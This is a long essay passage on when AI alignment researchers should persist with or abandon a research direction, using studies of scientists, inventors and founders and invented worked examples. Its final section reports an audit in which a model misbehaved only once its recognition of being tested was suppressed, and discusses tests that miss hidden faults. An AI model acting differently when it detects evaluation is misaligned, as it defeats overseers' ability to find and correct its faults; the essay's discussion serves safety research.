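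Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists. Azoulay and colleagues did not find that these scientists had used their power over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. In some subfields, a scientist's former collaborators may have kept newcomers out even after the scientist died, particularly where they formed a tight network or could limit access to funding and publication.

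This is evidence about who enters a field, and it doesn't show that insiders refused to change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The newcomers' success also makes it harder to attribute the whole pivot penalty to lost skill, since they did well in an unfamiliar subfield after its leader died. They were probably not typical pivoters, though, because they chose when to enter and may have brought methods the subfield lacked.

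They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Alignment is far smaller than biomedicine, and its leading figures get a lot of open criticism, including from Wentworth. Still, one reader of the DeepMind team's December post blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability partly on a culture of "genius worship". A newcomer who thinks a famous researcher's approach is failing may well assume she has misunderstood it. That assumption is often sensible, but if she was right, it would delay that discovery.

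### Doubts that stay private

The same reader thanked Neel Nanda for explaining his team's change of direction, because "most people pivot quietly". Quiet pivots are hard to count, but psychologists have studied a similar question, how often scientists lose faith in their own published results without telling anyone.

Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, invited psychologists to submit public statements about findings of their own in which they had lost confidence because of their own mistakes. They received 13 statements. In their anonymous survey of 316 scientists, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% of these cases were on public record.

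The most common reason for staying silent, mentioned by 68% of respondents, was not feeling sure enough. Almost half thought disclosure was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and about a quarter worried about how others would see the admission. Shame is therefore only part of the explanation, and many respondents may have been waiting to feel certain but never did.

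Rohrer and colleagues advertised the survey mostly in online groups for psychologists, including some about research methods, so the respondents don't represent scientists in general. People who had doubted their own work may also have been keener to answer. Losing confidence in one finding is also a much smaller matter than leaving a research direction. Even so, many of these scientists had recognised a failure of their own and kept it to themselves, which counts against the idea that researchers can't recognise their failures.

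One of the 13 statements does show how hope can distort judgement at an earlier stage. Richard Lucas excluded some participants from a study because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that explanation compelling, but admits that he and his co-author would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted. A researcher who examines only her disappointing results this closely will end up too confident in her approach, even if each correction she makes is reasonable.

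Scientists have some reason to fear for their reputations when other people find mistakes in their work. According to *The Retraction Penalty*, researchers who retract a paper also lose citations to their earlier work if they did not report the problem themselves. Each earlier paper loses only about 0.09 citations a year, but an average author has about 26 earlier papers, so the combined loss is nearly as large as the loss to the retracted paper. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that people who correct themselves have less to fear, and cite several who got a warm response from other psychologists. Researchers who change direction have even less to admit, because an approach can fail without anyone having made a mistake.

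A researcher who gives up on a method without telling anyone can badly mislead others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project using the method gives an encouraging result 60% of the time if the method is sound and 20% of the time if it is weak. Ten researchers try it independently. Two get encouraging results and publish them. The other eight don't, and they give up and say nothing. An undecided reader who hears only about the two successes would become 90% confident that the method is sound. If the same reader knew about all ten attempts, that probability would be about 3%.

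A newcomer might then spend six months finding out what eight people could have told her. If ten newcomers did the same, they would waste five years of work in total, in a field that may not have many years left. Funders and companies that rely on published results would also overrate the method.

A correction also has to be easy to find. Rohrer and colleagues describe a German weekly newspaper that reported a psychological finding in 2018 as if it still held, although a correction had already appeared. The journalist published her own correction within a month of learning this. If a researcher mentions her doubts only to friends, most people will be as unaware of them as the journalist was of the correction.

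### One researcher who explained his departure

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) described changing direction while he was doing it. He had become convinced that a method built on sparse autoencoders would let people understand language models from end to end. He built a tool for it at a hackathon and worked on extending it in a training programme run by Nanda. Later he searched a small Google model for the circuits that make it refuse requests, and found little of interest. He doesn't think his individual results were very good or informative. He changed his mind because of his overall impression that the inside of a model is messy in ways that existing theories can't explain.

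He used "prosaic" interpretability to mean building up an understanding of models from observation, without relying on a theory of how networks work. He had several reasons for the move besides the weakness of the old methods. He had lacked good mentors and collaborators, and he thought he had managed himself poorly. Above all, he had learned that he didn't enjoy working on fundamental methods. So his move was only partly a response to evidence of failure, since he was also badly suited to the work.

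Tan appears to have had little to lose materially by changing direction. He had spent six months trying to make progress on mechanistic interpretability, and he already had a place with Owain Evans, a researcher whose work he admired. But it troubled him that everyone else seemed to be growing more hopeful. Start-ups were turning interpretability into products and long-standing critics were withdrawing their objections, and he felt "very conflicted" about leaving then.

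Other people's optimism is social pressure, but it is also evidence, because some of them knew more than he did. Wentworth's selection story gives a reason to discount that evidence. People who get nowhere with a method tend to leave, so those who still work on it will be more hopeful on average than everyone who has tried it. A newcomer who wants a fair estimate should also ask people who have left.

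Three months later, the DeepMind team cut back its own autoencoder research. The decision fits Tan's pessimism about the tool but doesn't show that he had good grounds for it in December, when he was relying on a few small projects and his impression of the field. He still liked some parts of the research, and he had protected himself against being wrong by continuing to follow it and not ruling out a return.

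His account can't show how often researchers flinch from the evidence or stay out of loyalty, because he left and was willing to write about it. A researcher who stays because she can't bear to look at the evidence is unlikely to publish an essay saying so.

### Which costs belong in the decision

Researchers have some good reasons to hesitate before changing direction. A researcher who moves may need a year to become competent again, may have to live on savings for part of that year, and may find that others are slow to trust her. She can avoid these drawbacks by staying, so she should weigh them in her decision. But if she has already spent four years on her old direction, those years are gone whether or not she moves, so they shouldn't count against moving.

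People find it hard to ignore what they have already spent. In an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, business students played an executive allocating a company's research money between two divisions. Some chose a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly. In the next round, they gave it more money than students who had been told that someone else made the first choice. The money was imaginary, so the experiment can't show how strongly this tendency affects a scientist with a career at stake. But it suggests she could usefully ask whether she would join her present project today if a colleague had started it.

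A researcher's past work matters to this decision because of the skills she gained from it. If four years on autoencoders made her unusually good at running experiments on large models, then moving to a job that doesn't use this skill has a real disadvantage. She should count the skill once, as part of what she could still achieve by staying, and not again by feeling obliged to stay because of the years she has spent.

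The difference can change the decision. In the earlier invented example, the current direction A was worth 0.43 and the alternative B was worth 0.65, so moving made sense unless it would reduce B's value by more than about 34%. Suppose the researcher estimates the reduction at 40%, with 15 points for relearning, 10 for months without pay in which she could do little research, 5 for being less well known, and 10 for the embarrassment of having been wrong. At 40%, B is worth 0.39 and she would stay, but if she leaves out the embarrassment, the reduction is 30%, B is worth about 0.46, and she should move.

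Embarrassment and identity sometimes matter to the decision. Someone who has thought of herself as an interpretability researcher for years may work badly for a while after switching, and that lost work counts against switching. Tan's motivation also affected his output, though it pushed him towards leaving. A researcher is entitled to care about her own happiness too, but she should count it as something she wants for herself, and not let it lower her estimate of how much good B would do.

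Some drawbacks of changing direction exist only because other people judge badly. If funders support whoever has visible results, they will hesitate to pay a researcher in the first months of a new direction, when she has none. She is right to take this into account, even if the funders are making the mistake Wentworth describes. A funder who offered her a salary for those months would remove the financial risk and might change her decision. But the switch would still take months, and if powerful AI is only a few years away, the lost time may matter more than the financial risk.

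## Whether a field needs some researchers to persist

Researchers could each be right to leave an approach even when the field would be better off if some of them stayed. Suppose a researcher counts only what she would really lose by moving, and rightly decides to leave. If her colleagues have the same evidence and reason as well as she does, they will all leave too, and nobody will find out whether the approach would have worked.

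In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) uses an invented story about chemists in 1787 to illustrate why a field might need some researchers to persist. The evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning by 51% to 49% until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. Every rational chemist changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher thinks anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some of them to switch more slowly, because the evidence was so evenly balanced. He also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

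To study the problem more exactly, Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each individual the better chance, so everyone uses them, and if only model-building would have worked, they never find the answer. In one version of his calculation, the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it is

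p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches that limit as people join. Each person adds less than the one before, so once enough people use X-rays, another chemist may do more good by building models, even though she thinks that method is worse.

### Four researchers and two approaches

In this invented example, the same formula applies to four alignment researchers. Approach A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) when n people work on it. Approach B is half as likely to succeed with the same number of people, so its formula uses 0.3 instead of 0.6. The table shows the chance that at least one approach succeeds, under three assumptions about how the two are related.

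| Split | A and B succeed independently | B can succeed only where A does | A and B never both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on A | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Three on A, one on B | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.675 |
| Two on each | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

If A and B are independent, the best plan is to have three people on A and one on B. A fourth person on A would raise its chance of success by only 0.0375. On B, she would have a 0.15 chance of success. Since A fails with probability 0.475 when three people work on it, her work on B raises the chance that at least one approach succeeds by 0.15 × 0.475, or about 0.07.

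If B can succeed only where A does, her work on B adds nothing, and the group loses what she would have added to A. In general, she should work on B if more than a quarter of B's chance of success lies in worlds where A fails, since 0.0375 is a quarter of 0.15. Variety helps when approaches fail in different worlds, but two approaches that look very different can still fail in the same ones.

Kitcher assumed that his two methods never both succeed, which is the case where dividing researchers between them helps most. He made this assumption to simplify the algebra and says he gets similar results without it. That may be true for many pairs of methods, but it can't be true when one method works only if the other does. The assumption also matters in alignment if, as Christiano suspects, many approaches share causes of failure. For example, a field that divided its researchers between debate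 and amplification would get little protection against the off-camera failure Christiano described.

### Credit for being first

Researchers may spread out without anyone planning it. Kitcher imagined a second group of chemists who care only about winning a prize for the molecule. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive.

In the example, suppose A and B never both succeed. If all four researchers work on A, each has a 0.14 chance of the prize. One who moves to B has a 0.15 chance, so she moves. The three who remain now have a 0.175 chance each, and none of them wants to follow her. The selfish group therefore reaches a three-to-one split, and no other split is better. If each researcher had instead chosen the more promising approach, all four would have stayed on A.

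In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens used this kind of reasoning to explain the priority rule, under which scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He sees the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little to the first.

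This mechanism is less reliable when both approaches might succeed. Suppose A and B succeed or fail independently, and each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. A researcher then has a 0.14 chance of the prize if she stays on A and a 0.11 chance if she moves to B, so she stays, even though the group would do better if she moved.

Economists had found a similar problem. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) agree that several teams can work on one problem without wasting effort, but conclude that rivals for a single prize choose projects that are too similar. If one of two rivals switches to a less obvious project, they are less likely to both succeed, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises. On average each rival gets half of that improvement, but the one who switched bears all of the extra cost.

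*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) raises another objection, that rewarding only the first discovery discourages people from repeating each other's experiments. Kitcher and Strevens assume in their arguments that the findings would hold up if someone did. In alignment, a second success may also be worth a lot, because developers could combine two methods that have different weaknesses, but credit for being first would not reward the second success enough. So an alignment researcher shouldn't assume that ordinary ambition has already put the right number of people on her approach.

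### When everyone gives up too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each method is. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher of science, studied groups that have to learn this by using the methods. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) describes a simulation in which scientists choose between two methods, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9%. In each round, every scientist tries the method she thinks is better 1,000 times, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method.

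Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. If the better method has an unlucky run and everyone hears of it, they may all drop the method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When fewer people hear of the unlucky run, some keep using the method and can later win the others back.

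Strong initial opinions also protect a group from this mistake, since one bad run doesn't change anyone's mind. Scientists with very strong opinions did best when they shared all their results, but when they shared little, they were often still divided at the end. Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test both options properly and then ends.

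Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. Bacteria are the main cause, but for decades most doctors blamed acid. Zollman attributed this largely to Eddy Palmer's 1954 study, which found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people because Palmer used an unsuitable stain. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann checked 162 English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found only four that mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Most researchers had apparently given up the idea already. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find, because when a misleading result spreads widely, more people have a chance to notice its flaws.

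Zollman's effect is also fragile in the simulations themselves. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) ran them under many more conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the two methods are almost equally good. With ten researchers doing 1,000 trials a round, the advantage fell below two percentage points once the better method worked 51% of the time, and from 52.5% upwards they could detect none. In groups of 100, scientists who shared everything settled on the better method in about 99% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. Those who heard only from two neighbours always settled on it too, but took 1,977 rounds.

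Rosenstock and colleagues agree with Zollman that researchers need to disagree for a while, but they think there are better ways to achieve this than hiding good data from people who have too little. A group can share all its data and still avoid giving up too early if some members are stubborn, or some deliberately keep testing the option that looks worse. It can also require more data before anyone treats the matter as settled.

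Alignment seems closer than most sciences to the conditions where Zollman's effect appears, because few people work on each approach and a handful of experiments can change many minds. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well these simple simulations match any real field, so the resemblance is weak evidence that alignment needs some researchers to persist. It also doesn't justify keeping failures private. An interpretability researcher who still believes in sparse autoencoders should want everyone to see the tests in which linear probes outperformed them. She can publish her own failures too and keep working on the tool.

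### What she has to know about the others

"Someone should keep working on this" is a claim about how a field should divide its researchers, so it may be true without giving a particular researcher any reason to stay. To use it as a reason, she has to know roughly how many others will stay, how much one more person would add, and whether her approach could succeed where theirs would fail.

In the example with independent approaches, the argument supports keeping one person on B but not a second, because moving her to A would raise the chance of success from 0.57 to 0.60. If all four researchers stay on B because each thinks someone should, three of them are misapplying the argument, and their chance of success is only 0.28. If they all leave for A instead, their chance is 0.56, only slightly below the best possible. With these figures, a group that can't coordinate should worry much more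 about everyone staying than about everyone leaving.

The four researchers could coordinate a little without talking. If each independently stays on B with probability one in four, the average chance of success is about 0.574, roughly a third of the way from the result with everyone on A to the best result. They could get the rest of the improvement by asking each other who plans to stay.

The person who stays should generally be the one who would lose most by moving or who is unusually good at the work. Kitcher adds that perseverance and personal investment can sometimes help a field by keeping people working on neglected ideas. Someone who can't bear to give up four years' work may therefore help her field by staying, but she has no reason to think so if a dozen colleagues feel the same way.

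She also has to avoid counting the benefit of variety twice. Her counterfactual impact depends on what others do, so if everyone else leaves her approach, she should raise her estimate of the impact she would have by staying. If switching approaches still looks better after that adjustment, the field's need for variety is not a further reason to stay.

The DeepMind team's case for proxy tasks was properly a case for one more researcher to work on them, and it would weaken if nearly everyone followed the team. Because Gao and his colleagues are still working on ambitious interpretability, others can leave it more easily. A researcher deciding today would want to know how many such groups remain and how long they intend to continue. She would also want to know whether they are working on the part she thinks matters, since ten people extending one tool do not cover a direction that needs a different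 tool.

Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one. That is much harder in alignment, where a method can appear to work on a system that is hiding its faults. Each additional approach adds a chance of false success as well as real success. Suppose the researcher on B has a 0.07 chance of saving a situation in which A fails, but also a 0.05 chance of persuading a company to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. If the two outcomes matter equally, her work on B is worth only about 0.02, and she would do more good as the fourth person on A.

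### A small field with little time

In a large field, a few people working on a weak approach hardly reduce the overall chance of success. If 40 researchers worked on A in the example, its chance of success would be so close to its limit of 0.6 that losing one of them would barely change it. But in a field of two, moving one researcher from A to B lowers the overall chance from 0.45 to about 0.41, even if the approaches are independent. With three researchers on A, moving one to B raises the overall chance only slightly.

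Having less time has a similar effect. Suppose the four researchers have half as long, so each achieves half as much. The chance of success is now 0.45 if all four work on A, and 0.44 if three work on A and one on B. Concentrating is therefore slightly better, whereas spreading out was better with the full time.

Disagreement also takes time to resolve. Zollman (2007) found a trade-off between how reliably a group reaches the right conclusion and how fast. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) points out that whatever keeps a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. Stubborn geologists could wait decades for better evidence about the continents, but alignment researchers may not have that long.

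A researcher may have reason to persist with a slow approach even when powerful AI is expected soon. If nearly everyone else has planned for it to arrive within five years, an approach that needs fifteen could still succeed in worlds where AI takes longer and the other methods fail. She should still consider that, in those worlds, the others would have time to take up her approach later. The case for starting now is strongest if adding more people later wouldn't speed up the work.

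One person may also be too few. In another version of Kitcher's calculation, an approach makes little progress until enough people work on it. If it needs five people to reach its full chance of success, a single researcher gives it only about a tenth of that chance. Kitcher noticed that a large community could get stuck on one method because nobody gains by being the first to leave. His remedy was to let the head of a laboratory move several people at once. An alignment researcher whose colleagues have all left such an approach may do better to recruit four others, or to join those former colleagues, than to continue alone.

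## Procedures for deciding when to reconsider

A researcher can decide badly if she compares her approach with the alternatives too often. If she does it every day, she loses working time and perhaps the conviction she needs to finish anything. She is also more likely to abandon a sound approach because of chance bad results. Suppose that work on a sound approach looks hopeless in one week out of twenty. If she judges it every week on that week's results alone, and leaves the first time it looks hopeless, she has a 92% chance of leaving within fifty weeks. If she judges it only four times in that period, with the same 5% risk of a mistake each time, the chance is about 19%.

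A researcher does better to decide in advance when she will reconsider her approach, such as at the end of a project or when a much more capable model is released, and to work without second-guessing herself in between. A surprising result can justify reconsidering sooner if it affects an assumption her approach depends on. Most of the evidence on how to make these decisions comes from studies of executives, inventors, students and founders of firms, because hardly anyone has run experiments on how scientists make them.

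### Naming the result that would end a project

Before starting a project, a researcher can write down which result would make her stop. She picks the assumption that would hurt the project most if it were false, and an observation that would be much more likely in that case. She then sets a threshold and a deadline, and tells someone else the plan. For example, a designer of behavioural tests might promise to stop if, by the end of March, her tests have caught fewer than half of the faults that colleagues planted in a model. Committing in advance makes it harder for her to dismiss a bad result later by deciding that the faults were unrealistic.

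Rules that people write for themselves seem to work poorly. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. Giving the executives better information did not reduce the bias much, and neither did asking them to commit to their own stopping rule at the launch. Committing them to a predetermined rule instead was one of the two most effective remedies, though some bias remained. Self-written rules may work poorly because people who hope to continue write rules that are easy to satisfy or argue with. The researcher could avoid this by asking a colleague or funder to set the threshold.

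The rule may also measure the wrong thing. Her tests could catch every planted fault but miss the real ones, or a bug in her software could make a good test fail. She can still reasonably let a rule automatically end a project of a few months. A mistake matters far more for a whole research direction, so there the rule should only require her to compare the direction with the alternatives.

### Limiting the time for exploration

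In exploratory work, a researcher often can't name a decisive result in advance because she doesn't yet know what she is looking for. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind sets a time limit instead. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working, and to drop it if there is no sign that it is. Researchers can follow their curiosity during that time, but every few days they stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they are wasting their time. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would show whether their insight is real, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they find no such task and still want to continue, the team advises them to extend only once and to set a time limit on the extension.

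In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the original model it was made from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model rechecks its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. They designed a test only after forming this guess. In the test, the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to recheck it. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

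Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic does similar work, finds such tests useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. One of his projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project too early. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can relax the limit because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models that few people have studied. The DeepMind team doesn't expect many of its readers to have these advantages.

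The right time limit depends on how many ideas the researcher has. Suppose, with invented figures, that one idea in ten is sound, and that a sound idea shows promise within two weeks 40% of the time and within eight weeks 70% of the time. In 48 weeks she could try 24 ideas for two weeks each and find 0.96 sound ones on average, or try six for eight weeks each and find 0.42. The shorter limit is better even though it discards 60% of the sound ideas she tries. But if she has only six ideas, she would find just 0.24 sound ones by spending two weeks on each, so she should give them longer. Few researchers have more than a handful of research directions to choose from, so a two-week limit suits projects much better than directions.

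### Supposing that the project has failed

A project can pass its early tests and still fail later for a reason that someone suspected but never mentioned. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends that teams hold a *premortem* to bring out such reasons. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep back out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader uses it to improve the plan. In one military project, someone who had been silent until the premortem pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

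In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Klein cited a 1989 experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the experimenters found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and did not assess how good the reasons were.

Later experiments are more informative. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found more risks that were both creative and plausible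 in the premortem teams' lists. Those teams also more often found the surprising risks that people had missed in the real case on which the exercise was based.

Researchers have rarely measured whether a premortem improves what people then do. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, tested it on 52 army cadets in field exercises. Teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less with a premortem than with a standard military method. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports less encouraging results from three studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence but also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem did no more to improve their results than people in the comparison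 groups.

In Gandhi and colleagues' studies, people did the premortem alone and considered their own performance, which may be easier to excuse than a team's plan. But an alignment researcher could easily make the same mistake. If she imagines that her tests failed because powerful AI arrived too soon, she has no reason to change the tests. She can guard against this by also asking what she could have noticed earlier and what she would then have done.

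A researcher can probably do a useful premortem alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a small experiment with 43 students that detected no difference in confidence between those who did it in groups and those who did it alone. Each reason she writes down is only a short failure story, so she still has to judge how probable it is. Lowering her confidence helps if she was overconfident, but makes her decision worse if her estimate was already accurate.

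### Asking someone with no stake in the answer

Someone who has not worked on the approach can read the researcher's theory of change, results and best alternative, and then recommend whether she should continue. This reviewer has no past effort to justify, but the researcher may ignore the recommendation.

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* surveyed independent inventors who had received highly reliable advice to stop, and found that 29% kept spending money on their invention and 51% kept spending time on it. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and inventors who had already spent more also went on to spend more. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza, 2004), a related study of inventors who consulted a Canadian agency, found that those who had put in more time were more likely to discount the advice. A researcher should therefore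 arrange the review early, before she has invested much in her approach.

Letting the reviewer decide may work better than asking them only for advice. In the experiments with executives, bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop reduced the bias slightly more than a predetermined rule did. In research, a funder or team leader who did not choose the project could make this decision. But people who know enough about alignment to judge an approach often have a rival approach of their own, or friends who work on the one they are judging.

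The agency's advice to inventors was valuable because it predicted success and failure well. No reviewer of alignment work has such a record, because nobody has yet seen which approaches will make advanced AI safe. An outside reviewer can more reliably check the researcher's reasoning, for example whether she has counted the harm her method could do or relied on a favourable assumption without stating it.

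### What founders gained from testing their assumptions

These studies provide little evidence on whether people who stop sooner do better afterwards, but randomised trials with start-up founders provide more. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. One group, chosen at random, also learned to predict how their idea would perform and to test the prediction rigorously, while the others followed their intuition.

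Innovation Growth Lab reports that 49% of the founders who learned to test their predictions switched ideas at least once, compared with 21% of the others. Within nine months, 40% of the first group and 35% of the second had given up, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of this size. Founders in the first group were no more likely to have earned any revenue by then, but their revenue came earlier and was higher on average.

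*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones, for a total of 759 firms. Instructors taught both groups the same tools, such as surveys and customer interviews, but taught only the treated group to write down a theory of why the business would succeed, derive predictions from it and use the tools to test them. One founder who sold electronics thought customers cared about solving their problem, not about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

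The table shows the estimated effect of the training on the share of founders who gave up and on average revenue.

| Trial | Firms | Giving up (percentage points) | Revenue (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +10,799 |
| Milan 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +1,517 |
| Turin 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | +3,254 |
| London 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | +12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | +6,999 |

Treated founders also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier. Unlike in the first trial, the training had no clear effect on the total number of pivots, or major changes to a startup's product or customers. But treated founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once, and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice.

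The effect on revenue is less certain than the effect on giving up. Many firms earned nothing while one added almost €1.5 million, so a few successful firms could change the average a lot. Of the four trials, only the Turin trial shows a clear effect on revenue by itself.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple decision rule. Let p be the probability that the present idea will succeed, q the probability the founder expects for her next idea, and t the lowest probability she will accept. Then she should

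- commit to the present idea if p > t
- pivot if p < t and q > t
- give up if p < t and q < t

The training may help founders rank their ideas and try the best first. If those fail, the remaining ideas look poor, so founders pivot once or twice and then stop. The training may also make founders more aware of how an idea could fail, which raises t and leads more of them to give up. Camuffo and colleagues proposed this explanation to fit the results, and they call for more direct tests of it.

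A higher t also makes founders more likely to give up ideas that would have succeeded. Novelli, Coali and Gambardella (2022) raise this worry in *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Innovation* and point out that nobody can observe what an abandoned idea would have been worth. The higher average revenue is some reassurance, but it can't show how many good ideas the founders gave up.

### How far founders resemble alignment researchers

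Founders and alignment researchers both spend years on ideas that may be wrong, and have to decide whether to continue, change or stop. But the founder with the memory cards could count his sales. A researcher can find out within weeks whether her tests catch planted faults, but not whether they would catch the faults of a system nobody has built. The trials therefore support testing the early steps in a theory of change, where feedback exists, but give much less support for a decision that depends on the last step.

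Researchers already know how to test hypotheses, so similar training might help them less. But they don't always apply this skill to their own choice of work, as the DeepMind team found with autoencoders.

An alignment researcher should also compare her options with each other rather than copy the founders' threshold, and give up alignment work altogether only if none of them is worth her time. Many investors might reject odds as low as the 10% Christiano gives ARC, but ARC's work is still the best direction for him if every alternative would reduce the risk by less.

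### One result and three decisions

Suppose a researcher designs behavioural tests, so her method depends on faults being visible in testing. She then reads a result like the one from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where misbehaviour appeared only once researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. She can work through five questions in order:

1. Had she already counted the worlds where faults stay hidden?
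2. How probable are those worlds now?
3. What is her best alternative?
4. How much of its value would she lose by switching?
5. What cheap test would tell the worlds apart?

The table shows three invented sets of answers. Her current tests catch most serious faults in "visible" worlds, where they add 1 point to the chance of a good outcome, but miss nearly all of them in "hidden" worlds. Monitoring models in real use would add 0.2 points in visible worlds and 0.8 in hidden ones. The values come from the formula used earlier.

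| | Staying | Adapting | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hidden worlds before the result | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability after the result | 45% | 40% | 70% |
| Value of her present tests | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Best alternative | Monitoring | Changed tests | Monitoring |
| Value of the alternative | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Share lost by switching | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Value after that loss | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

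The researcher who stays had long ago allowed for hidden worlds and assumed her tests were useless there. The result barely changes her estimate of their probability, because she expected models to learn to recognise tests in either kind of world. She works outside the AI companies and can't alter a model's activations, so her best alternative is monitoring, which would take a lot of retraining. Switching would be worthwhile only if hidden worlds had a probability above about 59%. She can think of one quick test, but it would give the right answer only 60% of the time. She skips it because even a bad result would raise the probability only to 55%. She writes down the 59% figure and goes back to work until the next generation of models comes out.

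The researcher who adapts had hardly considered hidden worlds. She thinks the result is six times as likely in a hidden world as in a visible one, so her probability of being in a hidden world rises from 10% to 40%, and the value of her tests falls by a third. She works with open models, so she can suppress their ability to recognize tests before she runs her own. She expects the changed tests to add 0.9 points in visible worlds and 0.5 in hidden ones.

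In a two-week trial, she runs her tests on several models with and without the suppression. If it brings out faults that she had missed, worlds with hidden faults become more probable, and she has already seen that the changed tests work. She also has to check that the suppression isn't causing the misbehaviour, which Google DeepMind describes as a core difficulty. One way is to subtract a random direction of the same size from the activations and see whether the models misbehave as much. If the suppression brings out nothing new, either the faults were already visible or the suppression can't reveal them. Either way, she should keep her original tests.

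The researcher who leaves works at a company that relies on her tests to decide whether to release a model. In hidden worlds, her tests do harm because they reassure the company about models it should hold back. She estimates this harm at 0.2 points. She has asked the company to treat her results as provisional, but it has not changed its decisions. She has also tried suppressing models' ability to recognize tests, but doing so revealed none of the faults that colleagues had planted. The company's monitoring team has offered her a job that uses most of her skills.

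The researcher's best quick test would be right 70% of the time. Even a result favoring visible worlds would lower the probability of hidden ones only to 50%, and leaving her current approach is the better choice whenever that probability is above about 49%, so she switches without running the test. Monitoring is still worth more than her present tests even if she has overestimated its value by a factor of two.
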